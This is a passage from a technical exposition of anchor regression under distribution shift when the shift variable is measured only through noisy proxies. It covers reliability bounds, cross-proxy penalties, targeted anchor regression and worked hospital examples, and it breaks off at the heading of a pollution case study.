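An analyst who can't determine ρ may still be able to say that it is at least some value ρ_min. For every b, the worst-case error falls as ρ rises, so its value at ρ_min is an upper bound for all the remaining possibilities:

worst-case error ≤ E[R²] + (λ/ρ_min)·(E[RW])²/E[W²]

To minimize this bound, the analyst runs proxy anchor regression with λ/ρ_min in place of λ. The minimized objective is then an upper bound on the error over the intended range of shifts, and the bound is exact if ρ = ρ_min.

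Suppose the analyst in the example is confident that the noise in W has a standard deviation of at most 2. The variance of W is 9, so ρ is at least 1 − 4/9 = 5/9, and the penalty becomes 5/(5/9) = 9. The best coefficient is then b = 0.5, and its error is at most 10.5 for every shift up to a mean square of 6. If the proxy is in fact perfect, this coefficient's worst-case error is 9.5, only about 0.05 above the optimum. In this example, a fairly rough limit on the noise therefore makes the uncertainty about ρ almost harmless.

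Partial identification means giving bounds for a value that the data cannot identify. It is often called sensitivity analysis when the bounds depend on an assumed strength of the hidden influence, as *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2024) explains for unrecorded confounders. *Partial Identifiability in Discrete Data With Measurement Error* (2020) recommends bounds from weak but credible assumptions when stronger assumptions about measurement error would be hard to defend. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) applies partial identification to distribution shifts and judges a predictor by its largest worst-case error over all models that fit the training data.

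With several shift variables, ρ_min has to be the lowest reliability in any direction. When the noise is uneven, this choice again over-protects in the directions where the proxy is more reliable.

### What the data can rule out

The records do put a lower bound on ρ. X and Y are related to W only through A, so a linear regression of W on X and Y can't explain more of the variance of W than A does. The share it explains, R², is therefore at most ρ. In the example, R² is 11/216, or about 0.051. Oberst and colleagues checked numerically that every ρ from 0.06 to 1 fits the records. The noise variance in Y reaches zero when ρ falls to the bound.

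*A Framework for Eliciting, Incorporating, and Disciplining Identification Beliefs in Linear Models* (DiTraglia and Garcia-Jimeno, 2015) derives a similar bound for an economic model with a treatment, an outcome and an instrument. The reliability of a noisily measured treatment is at least the larger of its squared correlations with the outcome and with the instrument. Economists often blame measurement error when two estimates of the same effect disagree, but DiTraglia and Garcia-Jimeno knew of no one who had checked that explanation against these bounds.

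The bound requires nothing extra, but it is weak when the proxy is only loosely related to X and Y. In the example, using ρ_min = 0.051 gives b = 1.247, which guarantees an error of at most 21.7 but has a training error of 15.5, nearly twice that of least squares.

Subject knowledge about other parts of the model can tighten the bound. DiTraglia and Garcia-Jimeno stress that beliefs about measurement error and about causal effects constrain each other, so researchers who state them separately can contradict themselves without noticing. In the example, the effect α of X on Y is negative whenever ρ is below 6/81, about 0.074, so claiming both that α is positive and that ρ is 0.06 would be inconsistent with the data. Anyone who is sure that a higher marker level doesn't reduce the severity of the disease can rule out values of ρ below 0.074, which raises ρ_min to 0.074 and lowers the guaranteed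 error from 21.7 to 19.4.

### Where a better bound can come from

The analyst usually needs data from outside the main records to get a useful bound. The most direct source is a validation sample, in which researchers measure the shift variable itself for some of the patients. The hospital could interview 200 patients at length about their access to care and compare their answers with distance. If the interviews captured access exactly, the squared correlation between access and distance would estimate ρ. An estimate of 0.4 would have a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.29 to 0.50 if the data were Gaussian, so the cautious choice for ρ_min would be 0.29.

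Internal validation samples make sense when the exact measurement is too expensive to take for everyone. *Sampling Strategies for Internal Validation Samples for Exposure Measurement–Error Correction* studies waist circumference as a proxy for the amount of fat around the organs. In its simulations, deliberately including people with extreme values had little benefit, so a simple random sample is usually enough.

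No exact measurement of access to care exists, and an interview is only a better proxy than distance. If the interview's errors are independent of the errors in distance, the squared correlation is too low and ρ_min is conservative. But if the two measures share errors, the correlation is too high and the bound may be false. *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error*, which covers studies of diet, recommends that researchers always add a sensitivity analysis when they calibrate against an imperfect reference.

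Published validation studies are cheaper but often leave a wide range of possible reliabilities. *A method for sensitivity analysis to assess the effects of measurement error* takes its figures from European studies of diet questionnaires, where the correlation between reported and true intake of fruit and vegetables was usually between 0.3 and 0.7. With classical error, these correlations correspond to reliabilities between 0.09 and 0.49. An intended λ of 5 would then become anything from about 10 to about 56, and only the larger value is safe for every reliability in that range.

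A figure from one population may also be wrong for another. *Estimation of the average treatment effect with variable selection and measurement error* calls the required similarity of the error processes transportability, and adds a sensitivity analysis because it isn't clear that the condition holds for its data. Even if the noise is the same in both populations, ρ can differ because it depends on how much the true values vary. Nab and Groenwold (2021), in *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation*, simulated blood pressure readings with a fixed noise variance of 30 and made the true values increasingly dependent on age. This spread out the true values, which raised the reliability from 0.625 to 0.98 without making the readings more accurate. Among people of the same age, the reliability was still 0.625.

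Borrowing the noise variance is therefore better than borrowing the reliability. The analyst can then divide the noise variance by the variance of W in the hospital's own records and subtract the result from 1 to get ρ. For a physical instrument such as a thermometer or an air sensor, the manufacturer's specifications may state the size of the error, but they cover only the error of the device. For example, a map gives the distance to a clinic almost perfectly, but distance is a poor measure of access. Treating the map's error as the only noise in the proxy would give a ρ close to 1 and almost no correction.

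Repeat measurements have the same limitation. If two readings of the same person have independent errors, half the mean squared difference between them estimates the noise variance. Nab and Groenwold used four blood pressure readings per woman, taken half an hour apart at an Australian maternity clinic, and found a noise variance of 48.3 and a reliability of 0.6. For a person's sodium intake, two interviews 3 to 10 days apart gave a reliability of 0.4. An error that recurs in every reading cancels in the difference, so the estimate of ρ is too high. Real changes between readings, as in the UK Biobank figures, make it too low. The Measurement Toolkit, a guide to measuring diet and physical activity, warns that it is often hard to separate the two. Recurring errors are the more serious problem for a lower bound on ρ, because they can make the bound too high.

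Nab and Groenwold also show how to correct for noise without repeat readings. They assumed that the noise variance of the first blood pressure reading was most likely 48 and lay between 37 and 59, and repeated the analysis for many values in this range. The estimated rise in creatinine per 10 mmHg of blood pressure was between 1.75 and 2.38 μmol/L, compared with 1.18 without a correction. The assumed range corresponds to reliabilities between about 0.5 and 0.7. In anchor regression, an analyst with the same uncertainty would use the lowest reliability, about 0.5, and double λ.

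Corrections of this kind need enough data. In a simulation by Nab and Groenwold with 125 people and a reliability of 0.625, the corrected slope had a higher mean squared error than the uncorrected one (0.026 against 0.015), because the correction also magnifies chance variation. Dividing λ by a small ρ_min has the same drawback.

If every patient has two readings with independent noise, the hospital can use the second reading as a second proxy instead of estimating ρ.

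## What a second proxy restores, and when it fails

Suppose the first hospital also asks its patients how easily they can get an appointment. Their answers, Z, are a second proxy for access to care. Some people complain more readily than others, which makes the answers noisy, but this has little to do with the reasons the distance to a clinic, W, can mislead. Whatever W and Z have in common should therefore come from access itself. Oberst and colleagues use this shared variation to remove the noise from the penalty. This restores the full guarantee of anchor regression, and the analyst doesn't need to know how reliable either proxy is.

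### The cross-proxy penalty

Both proxies depend on the shift variable A:

W = βᵀA + noise and Z = δᵀA + noise

The two noise terms must be independent of each other, of A, and of ε, the noise in the equations for X, Y and H. The proxies W and Z must each have the same number of components as A, and the matrices β and δ must be invertible, so that every direction of A affects both proxies. The analyst doesn't have to know β or δ.

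Cross-proxy anchor regression minimizes

E[R²] + λ·E[RWᵀ]·E[ZWᵀ]⁻¹·E[ZR]

Proxy anchor regression has E[WWᵀ] in the middle of its penalty, and the noise enters there because the noise in W is perfectly correlated with itself. To see that E[ZWᵀ] avoids this, write the residual as R = qᵀA + e again and compute the three factors:

- E[RWᵀ] = qᵀE[AAᵀ]β
- E[ZWᵀ] = δᵀE[AAᵀ]β
- E[ZR] = δᵀE[AAᵀ]q

No noise term survives in any of them. The inverse of the middle factor is β⁻¹E[AAᵀ]⁻¹(δᵀ)⁻¹, so β and δ cancel in the product, which leaves

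qᵀE[AAᵀ]·E[AAᵀ]⁻¹·E[AAᵀ]q = qᵀE[AAᵀ]q

This is E[(qᵀA)²], the penalty of anchor regression with A itself. Theorem 2 of Oberst and colleagues follows, which states that for every b and every λ ≥ −1, the cross-proxy objective equals the largest value of E[R²] under do(A := ν), over all ν with E[ννᵀ] ≤ (1+λ)·E[AAᵀ]. The robustness set therefore has the intended shape and size, even if the proxies measure some directions of A much better than others.

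The derivation uses only covariances, so the noise terms in the training data need only be uncorrelated with one another and with A. The proxies' units and signs don't matter. For example, distance rises and the questionnaire score falls as access gets worse, but the resulting minus sign appears in both E[RWᵀ] and E[ZWᵀ] and cancels.

### The solution in closed form

Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

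b = (2E[XXᵀ] + λ(L + Lᵀ))⁻¹ · (2E[XY] + λ(K₁ + K₂))

where

- L = E[XWᵀ]·E[ZWᵀ]⁻¹·E[ZXᵀ]
- K₁ = E[XWᵀ]·E[ZWᵀ]⁻¹·E[ZY]
- K₂ = E[XZᵀ]·E[WZᵀ]⁻¹·E[WY]

With unlimited data L is symmetric and K₁ equals K₂. In a sample they differ by chance, and the formula averages the two versions.

The difference between K₁ and K₂ also provides a free check on the assumptions. With one shift variable, K₁ = K₂ means that

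E[XW]/E[XZ] = E[YW]/E[YZ]

because both ratios equal β/δ. If the noise in distance is related to the patient's health, the ratios generally differ, and a large enough sample will show it. The check can't detect noise that W and Z share, because their covariance with each other, E[WZ], doesn't appear in it.

### What the second proxy reveals about the first

The previous section described four models that fit the same data on X, Y and W but have reliabilities ρ from 0.06 to 1. Suppose there is a second reading Z with the same dependence on A as W and independent noise of the same size. Z has the same covariances with X and Y as W does, but its covariance with W, E[WZ], is 9ρ, which is 9, 4.5, 0.9 and 0.54 in the four models respectively. Knowing E[WZ] is therefore enough to tell which model is right. If it is 0.9, the closed form with λ = 5 gives b = 0.969, the best coefficient for ρ = 0.1,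 whereas proxy anchor regression would still give 0.430.

For any two proxies of a single shift variable, the reliability of W is

ρ = E[WZ]·E[WR] / (E[ZR]·E[W²])

To verify this for A with variance 1, we can substitute E[WZ] = βδ, E[WR] = βq and E[ZR] = δq, which gives β²/E[W²], the share of the variance of W that comes from A. Any predictor's residual works, including Y itself, as long as q isn't zero.

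Nutrition researchers have long used the same calculation in the "method of triads", which compares three measures of diet whose errors are assumed to be independent. The formula is corr(W,Z)·corr(W,R)/corr(Z,R), and its square root is the correlation of W with the true value, called the validity coefficient. *Validity of the Diet Quality Questionnaire Compared with Observed Intake* applied the method to a questionnaire, a 24-hour recall and observed intake among adults in Rwanda. The *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error* found ten studies that used it. The review also reports that the estimated coefficient can exceed 1, or fail to exist because the number under the root is negative. Either problem can result from chance in a small sample or from errors that aren't independent.

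### Why an input can't be the second proxy

The hospital already records another noisy variable that depends on access to care, the blood marker X. It can't replace Z, because the residual Y − bX contains the noise in X.

In the earlier example, X, Y and W are each A plus independent noise. A proper second proxy Z would give E[ZR] = 1 − b. Using X instead gives E[XR] = 1 − 2b, where the extra −b comes from the variance of the noise in X. The penalty changes from (1−b)² to (1−b)(1−2b), and it is negative for every b between 0.5 and 1. Minimizing the objective with λ = 5 then gives b = 0.708 instead of 0.857. The objective's minimum is 0.98, although this predictor's error is 1.59 in training and 2.01 when the mean square of A is 6. Even a very large λ moves b only to 0.75, far from the invariant value of 1.

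An analyst with many inputs could use one as a proxy instead of an input. Its noise would then have to be unrelated to the outcome and to all the remaining inputs, a condition few clinical measurements meet.

### The link with instrumental variables

The cross-proxy penalty includes an old correction for measurement error, the instrumental-variable estimate. With one shift variable, noise in W dilutes the slope of the residual R on W. Using Z as an instrument for W gives the undiluted slope, E[ZR]/E[ZW] = q/β. Multiplying this by E[RW] = qβ gives the penalty q². The formula for ρ is the diluted slope divided by the undiluted one.

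Repeated measurements are a standard way to identify measurement error. *Double Machine Learning with Mismeasured High-Dimensional Controls* (2024) shows for a related problem that two measurements are enough if their errors are uncorrelated. Unlike the penalty, corrected slopes depend on the unit of W. *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (2025) works with two measures, each scaled to variance 1. Part of that variance is noise, so the usual instrumental-variable slope is in the wrong unit and needs a further correction.

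Comparisons of this kind suggest that proxies are often poor. Pancost and Schaller (2021), in *Measuring Measurement Error*, analysed 2,552 instrumental-variable regressions from 323 papers in leading economics and finance journals. They estimate that noise makes up over 30% of the variation in the average regressor, and more than 95% for some proxies. At about the average noise level (ρ = 0.7) and with λ = 5, using a single proxy would lower the limit on the mean square of the shift from 6 to 4.5, a moderate loss. For the worst proxies, the guarantee would be hardly wider than that of least squares.

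The second proxy can be a repeat of the first or a different kind of measure. *Generalizations to Corrections for the Effects of Measurement Error* (2021) treats repeats as a special case of instruments. It notes that most of the literature relies on repeats because the conditions for other instruments are hard to verify and an invalid instrument can cause a large bias even where the original measurement error did little harm. But repeats don't remove errors that recur in every reading, so the hospital would gain almost nothing by measuring the distance to the same clinic twice.

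### Proxies of different components

Two single-number proxies aren't enough if they measure different things. Suppose hospitals differ in access to care, A₁, and in diet, A₂, and let W = A₁ + noise and Z = A₂ + noise. If A₁ and A₂ are independent, E[ZW] is zero and the penalty is undefined. Oberst and colleagues point out that W and Z then form a single proxy with two components. Neither helps determine how noisy the other is, and only the weaker guarantee for one proxy applies.

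If access and diet are correlated, the formula still gives a penalty, but its value is wrong. For example, if the variances are 1, the correlation is 0.5, and a predictor's residual depends on A₁ − A₂, the correct penalty is 1 but the formula gives −0.5. The method would then reward the predictor for being sensitive to the shift.

If both proxies measure access (A₁) and neither reflects diet (A₂), the penalty is correct for access but omits diet. When access and diet are independent and λ = 5, the limit is 6 for access and 1 for diet. Protection against shifts in both requires two measures of each, such as distance and a questionnaire for access, and a food diary and a blood test for diet.

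Using more proxies than there are shift variables causes a different problem, because the matrix E[ZWᵀ] then has no inverse. Its sample estimate can be inverted only because of chance correlations. An analyst who is unsure how many background variables differ between hospitals therefore can't add every available measure to W and Z. A pseudo-inverse, which inverts the matrix only in the directions where it isn't zero, solves the problem with unlimited data, but in a finite sample the analyst still has to decide how many directions to keep.

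### Noise that the proxies share

Independence of the two noise terms is the condition most likely to fail. Suppose the hospital uses distance to a clinic and distance to a pharmacy as its proxies. Both overstate the difficulties of patients who live far out but own a car, so their errors are correlated.

Let W = A + noise and Z = A + noise, where A has variance 1 and the noise terms have covariance c. They are still independent of the residual's noise part e, so E[RW] = E[ZR] = q. But E[ZW] is now 1 + c, and the penalty becomes

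q²/(1 + c)

Adding λ times this to the training error E[e²] + q² gives E[e²] + (1 + λ/(1+c))·q². The objective is therefore the largest error over shifts with

E[ν²] ≤ 1 + λ/(1 + c)

With λ = 5 and c = 0.5, the limit is 4.33 instead of 6. The next table shows the effect in the example where X and Y are both A plus noise. Each proxy has noise variance 1.5, so its reliability is 0.4.

| Noise covariance c | Limit on E[ν²] | b | Minimized objective | Actual error at E[ν²] = 6 |
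|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 11 | 0.917 | 1.917 | 1.882 |
| 0 | 6 | 0.857 | 1.857 | 1.857 |
| 0.5 | 4.33 | 0.813 | 1.813 | 1.871 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 0.778 | 1.778 | 1.901 |
| 1.5 (identical noise) | 3 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 1.938 |

Two proxies with noise covariance c give the same guarantee as one proxy whose noise has variance c. The second proxy removes the independent part of the noise and leaves the shared part. When both proxies are equally noisy and c is positive, two are at least as good as one, though they may be only slightly better. If one is much cleaner, adding the other can narrow the guarantee. For example, with noise variances of 0.25 and 4, c can be as high as 1, and the cleaner proxy alone would then give a wider guarantee.

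A negative c makes the penalty too large, so the analyst gets more protection than intended but loses accuracy. In the first row of the table, the training error is 1.847, compared with 1.755 for the intended predictor. If c falls below −1, the penalty becomes negative.

Shared noise also makes the proxies look more reliable than they are. With c = 0.5, the formula for ρ gives 0.6 for a proxy whose reliability is 0.4. The data don't determine c or the true ρ, so the uncertainty left by using one proxy becomes uncertainty about the shared noise. An analyst who can put an upper bound on the shared noise can still correct for it. If at most a third of the covariance between W and Z comes from shared noise, multiplying λ by 1.5 is enough to cover the intended range.

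Studies of diet suggest that two measures from the same source often share noise. *Validation of a Semi-Quantitative Food-Frequency Questionnaire for Dutch Pregnant Women* notes that questionnaires and 24-hour recalls both rely on self-report, so their errors may be positively correlated and the questionnaire may look more valid than it is. The study therefore also used blood levels of folate, vitamin B12 and fatty acids, whose errors probably have other causes. The systematic review describes a calibration study in which the estimated correlations between questionnaire and recall errors were often well above zero. By the same reasoning, the hospital should choose a questionnaire over a second distance as its second proxy.

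Two proxies could be obtained cheaply by having two language models read each patient's notes and rate access to care, but the models' errors would probably overlap too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions and compared the ratings with human ones. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65. Some of that may be noise in the human ratings, which enters both models' errors. Taken at face value, a correlation of 0.65 with noise variances of 1.5 gives c ≈ 0.98 and a limit of about 3.5, while a single model would already give 3. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so choosing two very accurate models doesn't ensure independent noise.

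Choosing models from different families helps somewhat. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims, reading each model's verdict from its internal activations. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. With noise variances of 1.5, a correlation of 0.26 would raise the limit to about 4.6. This estimate is rough, because the formula is for numerical ratings and these were yes-or-no errors.

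### Trouble in small samples

The theorem assumes that the analyst knows E[ZWᵀ] exactly. With noisy proxies and few patients, the sample value can be far off or have the wrong sign. For example, with one shift variable and two proxies of reliability 0.05, each proxy has a noise variance of 19, and the true covariance of W and Z is 1. With 150 Gaussian data points, the sample covariance has a standard error of about 1.6 and is negative in roughly 27% of samples. With 500 points, it is still negative in about 13%. At a reliability of 0.4, it is almost never negative with either sample size.

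The next table shows the effect of a wrong value in the one-input example with λ = 5, when every other moment equals its true value.

| Sample value of E[WZ] | b from the closed form | Error at E[ν²] = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 0.857 | 1.857 |
| 0.1 | 0.981 | 1.964 |
| −0.5 | 1.125 | 2.359 |
| −2.6 | −12 | 1,159 |

A value that is positive but too small makes the penalty too large, which does little harm here. A negative value makes the penalty negative. At −0.5 the objective curves downward, so it has no minimum and the closed form returns its maximum. At −2.6 the objective has a minimum, but the negative penalty cancels nearly all of the squared error's curvature, so the minimum is very far from any sensible coefficient.

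Ordinary anchor regression doesn't have this problem for λ ≥ 0, because its sample penalty is a mean square and can't be negative. *Distributional robustness of K-class estimators and the PULSE* (2020) notes that the anchor regression solution almost always exists in a sample, even with fewer anchors than inputs. Proxy anchor regression has the same advantage. The noise in its proxy makes E[WWᵀ] larger and so keeps the matrix away from zero.

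Instrumental-variable estimates have a similar weakness because they also divide by an estimated covariance. With one instrument, the estimator has no finite mean, so *One Instrument to Rule Them All* (Angrist and Kolesár, 2021) uses the median to measure its bias. The paper also shows that accepting an estimate only if the instrument's correlation with the treatment has the expected sign roughly halves the median bias and leaves the coverage of confidence intervals unchanged. The hospital can take an equivalent precaution by rejecting the cross-proxy fit if patients who live farther away report better access.

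With a single shift variable, the analyst can also keep the objective convex by first estimating ρ from the two proxies and then running proxy anchor regression on W with λ/ρ in place of λ. If the estimate is negative or above 1, there is a problem with the sample or the assumptions, and the analyst can use a lower bound for ρ instead.

A single proxy is sometimes good enough. Dong and Millimet (2023), in *Embrace the Noise*, compare ordinary regression with the instrumental-variable correction, which is also biased in finite samples, and conclude that ignoring measurement error is sometimes acceptable. With a proxy reliability of 0.9 and λ = 5, proxy anchor regression lowers the limit only from 6 to 5.5, a predictable loss that a hospital with a few hundred patients could reasonably accept.

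### Two simulations

Oberst and colleagues also fitted cross-proxy anchor regression in the earlier simulation with three shift variables and λ = 5. W and Z each measured all three variables, with independent noise of equal size. The training sets had 150 or 500 data points, and A was fixed at (−2.83, 0.35, 0.71) in the test data. The errors of cross-proxy anchor regression matched those of anchor regression with A itself even as the noise increased, unlike the errors with one proxy.

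These results are medians. At low reliability, a few extreme estimates dominated the mean, especially with 150 data points. The medians show that the method usually works, but a hospital fits its model only once, so it has to consider the extreme cases too. The test shift also lies outside the guaranteed range, since its squared length is about 8.6 and the limit for λ = 5 is 6. The simulation therefore shows that the two methods behave alike under a strong shift, but it doesn't test the worst-case bound. In a further simulation with ten million data points, where chance hardly matters, cross-proxy and ordinary anchor regression also coincided at reliabilities of 10% and 50%.

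The other main simulation is the earlier one with three causes and three effects of Y, where using one proxy left more weight on the effects than using two. Proxy noise had variance 1 for the shift variables behind the causes and 9 for those behind the effects. Each cause had a coefficient of 1/4 in the equation for Y, and Y had a coefficient of 4 in the equation for each effect, so the regression coefficients of causes and effects were similar in size. The comparison covered 10,000 datasets of 100,000 points each.

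A smaller version shows how large the difference can be. Let the blood marker X₁ be a cause of severity Y, and let X₂ be the dose of a treatment that doctors give because of Y:

X₁ = A₁ + noise, Y = X₁ + noise, X₂ = Y + A₂ + noise

A₂ stands for local prescribing habits. All shift variables and noise terms have variance 1, and the proxies for A₂ have reliability 0.1. If the mean square of A₂ is at most s, the best coefficients are 1/(s+2) for the treatment and (s+1)/(s+2) for the marker, whatever the limit for A₁.

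| Method (λ = 5 where it applies) | Limit for A₂ | Weight on marker | Weight on treatment | Training error | Error at E[ν₂²] = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 1.222 |
| One proxy | 1.5 | 0.714 | 0.286 | 0.673 | 1.082 |
| Two proxies | 6 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.797 | 0.875 |
| Marker only | any | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With one proxy, the predictor remains close to least squares because the noise hides most of the variation in prescribing habits. Adding a second proxy makes it rely mainly on the marker while still using some information from the treatment, and its error stays below that of a predictor using only the marker until the mean square of A₂ exceeds 14. Like anchor regression, it protects equally against doctors who prescribe more and doctors who prescribe less, even if the hospital already knows which to expect in the next city.

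## Preparing for an expected shift, with a test on air-pollution data

A hospital sometimes knows in advance how the next place its model will be used differs from its own city. Suppose high values of A mean poor access to care, and that place is a rural district where access is worse. Anchor regression would protect the model equally against better and worse access, and the unnecessary protection against better access would reduce its accuracy. Oberst and colleagues therefore propose targeted anchor regression, in which the analyst supplies the mean and covariance of A expected after the shift.

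### A robustness set with a chosen centre and shape

Every variable has mean zero in the training data, so the predictors so far needed no intercept. A targeted predictor does need one and has the form b₀ + bᵀX. R still stands for Y − bᵀX, which makes the prediction error R − b₀. Let μ and Σ be the expected mean and covariance of A at deployment. If A is recorded, targeted anchor regression chooses b and b₀ to minimize

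E[R²] + qᵀ(Σ − E[AAᵀ])q + (qᵀμ − b₀)²

where q is again the effect of A on the residual, which the analyst can estimate by regressing R on A. The second term replaces the variation in A during training with the variation expected at deployment. The third is the square of the average error in the new place.

This objective is the expected squared error under the forecast shift. After the intervention the prediction error is qᵀν + e − b₀, so the mean squared error is

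E[e²] + qᵀΣq + (qᵀμ − b₀)²

Substituting E[e²] = E[R²] − qᵀE[AAᵀ]q gives the objective. It depends on ν only through its mean and covariance, so the analyst doesn't have to forecast the rest of ν's distribution.

The same predictor also minimizes a worst-case error, over all ν with

E[(ν − μ)(ν − μ)ᵀ] ≤ Σ

This set is an ellipsoid around μ instead of around zero. With one shift variable, it includes every town where access is the same for everyone and lies within √Σ of μ. For a given b, the best intercept is b₀ = qᵀμ, which makes the average error zero at the centre of the set. The worst-case error is then E[e²] + qᵀΣq, equal to the expected error. With any other intercept, the worst case is

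E[e²] + (√(qᵀΣq) + |qᵀμ − b₀|)²

which is larger than the objective whenever qᵀΣq is positive, because a shift can push the error further in the direction in which the intercept is already wrong. An analyst who changes the intercept after fitting can therefore no longer treat the objective as a bound.

Setting μ = 0 and Σ = (1+λ)·E[AAᵀ] gives ordinary anchor regression. If only the mean of A changes, Σ equals E[AAᵀ] and the middle term disappears. The best coefficients are then the least-squares coefficients, and the only correction is to add qᵀμ to every prediction.

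A change in the variance does affect the coefficients. In the example where X and Y are both A plus noise, with all variances equal to 1, the best coefficient is b = Σ/(Σ+1). Suppose A has mean −1 and variance 0.25 in the city where nearly everyone has a family doctor. Targeted anchor regression then gives b = 0.2 and b₀ = −0.8, with an error of 1.2 in that city. Least squares gives b = 0.5 and an error of 1.56, while anchor regression with λ = 5 gives b = 0.857 and an error of 1.76. Anchor regression does worse than least squares because a positive λ increases the weight on the blood marker, which should be lower in a city where access hardly varies.

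### When the forecast is wrong

Suppose the mean of A in the rural district rises to 2 while its variance stays at 1. The mean square of A is then 5, so untargeted anchor regression needs λ = 4 to cover the shift. The next table compares the errors if the forecast is right, if nothing changes, and if the mean moves equally far in the other direction.

| Predictor | b | b₀ | Error if the mean of A is 2 | Error if it is 0 | Error if it is −2 |
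|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Anchor regression, λ = 4 | 0.833 | 0 | 1.833 | 1.722 | 1.833 |
| Targeted, μ = 2, Σ = 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Targeted, μ = 1, Σ = 2 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 1.667 | 1.667 | 2.556 |

With a correct forecast, targeting removes all the extra error caused by the shift. But if access stays as it was, the predictor's error is as large as the one least squares would have made in the rural district, in the opposite direction. The forecast can be somewhat off, since the predictor beats both least squares and anchor regression when the actual mean lies between 1 and 3.5.

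A hospital that thinks the shift is as likely as not should set μ = 1 rather than μ = 2, because 1 is the mean of A averaged over the two possibilities. The variance of A rises to 2 because the mean is uncertain, so a larger Σ can account for doubt about μ. The last row of the table uses these values. The error is 1.667 with or without the shift, lower than anchor regression's in both cases, though the method still does poorly if access improves.

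### What one proxy corrects

If A is not recorded, the analyst can replace it with W throughout the objective, using the mean and covariance that W will have after the shift. If W is distance to the nearest clinic, a map and population figures for the new district might provide both. However, noise in W still shrinks the coefficient in the regression of the residual on W, so the intercept correction is too small.

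Suppose a single shift variable A has variance 1 and its proxy is W = A + noise, with reliability ρ. If the mean of A rises from 0 to μ, so does the mean of W. The residual's mean changes by qμ, where q is its slope on A. But its slope on W is only ρq, so the correction is ρqμ. With ρ = 0.4, the correction leaves 60% of this predictable bias. Oberst and colleagues analyse this mean shift in their Proposition A6.

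In the rural district the bias of least squares is 0.5·2 = 1, and a proxy with ρ = 0.4 gives an intercept of 0.4. The error is therefore 1.5 + 0.6² = 1.86, although the minimized objective is still 1.5. The intercept corrects only 40% of the bias, but this removes 64% of the bias's contribution to the error because that contribution is squared. Even so, targeting with this proxy has little advantage over proxy anchor regression with λ = 4, which has an error of 1.91 in the district. If the mean moves the other way, the error of proxy anchor regression is still 1.91, while the targeted predictor's is 3.46.

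An analyst who knows ρ can divide the intercept correction by it. If the analyst knows only that ρ lies between 0.4 and 1, a computed correction of 0.4 implies a true bias between 0.4 and 1. With the coefficient held at 0.5, an intercept of 0.7 then leaves a bias of at most 0.3.

Proxy noise does more harm when the forecast is a change in variance than when it is a change in the mean. Suppose the variance of A triples, from 1 to 3. The variance of the ρ = 0.4 proxy rises only from 2.5 to 4.5, because its noise doesn't grow with the shift. The term added to the objective is the squared slope times this increase, or (0.4q)²·2 = 0.32q², but the correct term is 2q². Noise shrinks the slope by a factor of ρ, so squaring the slope shrinks the term by ρ², whereas proxy anchor regression loses only a factor of ρ. The resulting b is 0.57 instead of 0.75.

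Targeting also assumes that the relation between the proxy W and A stays the same in the new place, because a targeted method treats a change in W as a change in A. If the rural district runs a free bus to the clinic, people there live farther away without having worse access, and the method corrects for a difference in access that doesn't exist. The untargeted methods use the proxy only in the training data, so they don't need distance to be a good measure of access anywhere else.

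### Two proxies restore the target

With a second proxy Z, the analyst can replace the diluted slope with the undiluted one, E[ZR]/E[ZW] = q/β, where β is the effect of A on W. After the shift, W has mean βμ, and multiplying it by this slope gives the full bias, qμ. The shift also changes the variance of W by β²(Σ − 1), and multiplying that by the slope squared gives q²(Σ − 1), the same term as in the objective with A itself. Oberst and colleagues prove in their Theorem 3 that two proxies restore the exact targeted objective.

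With unlimited data, two proxies of reliability 0.4 would therefore give b = 0.5 and b₀ = 1 in the rural district. In a small sample, dividing by E[ZW] is as risky here as in cross-proxy anchor regression, and an error in the slope now also affects the intercept, and through it every prediction.

Even with two proxies, the analyst still needs the mean and covariance of W after the shift, which must come from a source other than the training data.

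### Choosing a set without a forecast

Analysts can often say which kinds of change are plausible but not which one will happen. In *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022) evaluate a finished model instead of training a new one, searching a specified set of shifts for the one that harms the model most. In their running example, a model predicts disease from a patient's age, whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test, and the test's result. The analyst describes a change in testing policy by two numbers, one that raises or lowers the log-odds of a test for sick patients and one that does the same for healthy patients.

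If these numbers have no limits, the worst case is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. Subject knowledge is needed to rule out such absurd policies, because automatic ways of limiting the shift may not. In another of the paper's testing examples, taking the worst 20% of cases within each condition leads to the same policy. The evaluation works for nonlinear models and needs only training data, but the variables whose mechanisms change must be recorded, so it can't be applied directly to unrecorded access to care.

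The training environments can also determine the shape of the robustness set. In Londschien's example, where common shifts have size 1 along one axis and rare shifts have size 3 along the other, anchor regression had to stretch the set in both directions to cover the rare shifts. His alternative, CVaR (conditional value at risk) anchor regression, replaces the average squared mean residual across all environments with the average over the worst fraction α of them. With α = 0.1, the robustness set is a diamond that extends to 3 along the rare axis but only to 1 along the common one, so it covers the rare shifts without an additional penalty.

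Londschien tested the method on New York taxi fares, with the pickup zone as the shift variable. He trained on about six million trips from July 2019 and tested on trips from April 2020, during the pandemic. Reducing α and the penalty together lowered the average error in the worst tenth of zones while the mean error stayed about the same. When the shifts are Gaussian, a smaller α adds sampling variance without improving the shape.

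The diamond, like the ellipsoid of anchor regression, contains the mirror image of every shift, so it can't encode the expectation that access will get worse. The treatment of the intercept also matters here, unlike in anchor regression, where centring the data first and including the intercept in the penalty give the same predictor. Suppose there are no inputs and two environments, with Y equal to 0 in the one that has three quarters of the data and 1 in the other. With α = 1/4, centring first gives an intercept of 0.25, whereas including the intercept in the penalty gives 0.5, which makes the errors in the two environments equal.

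### The pollution study

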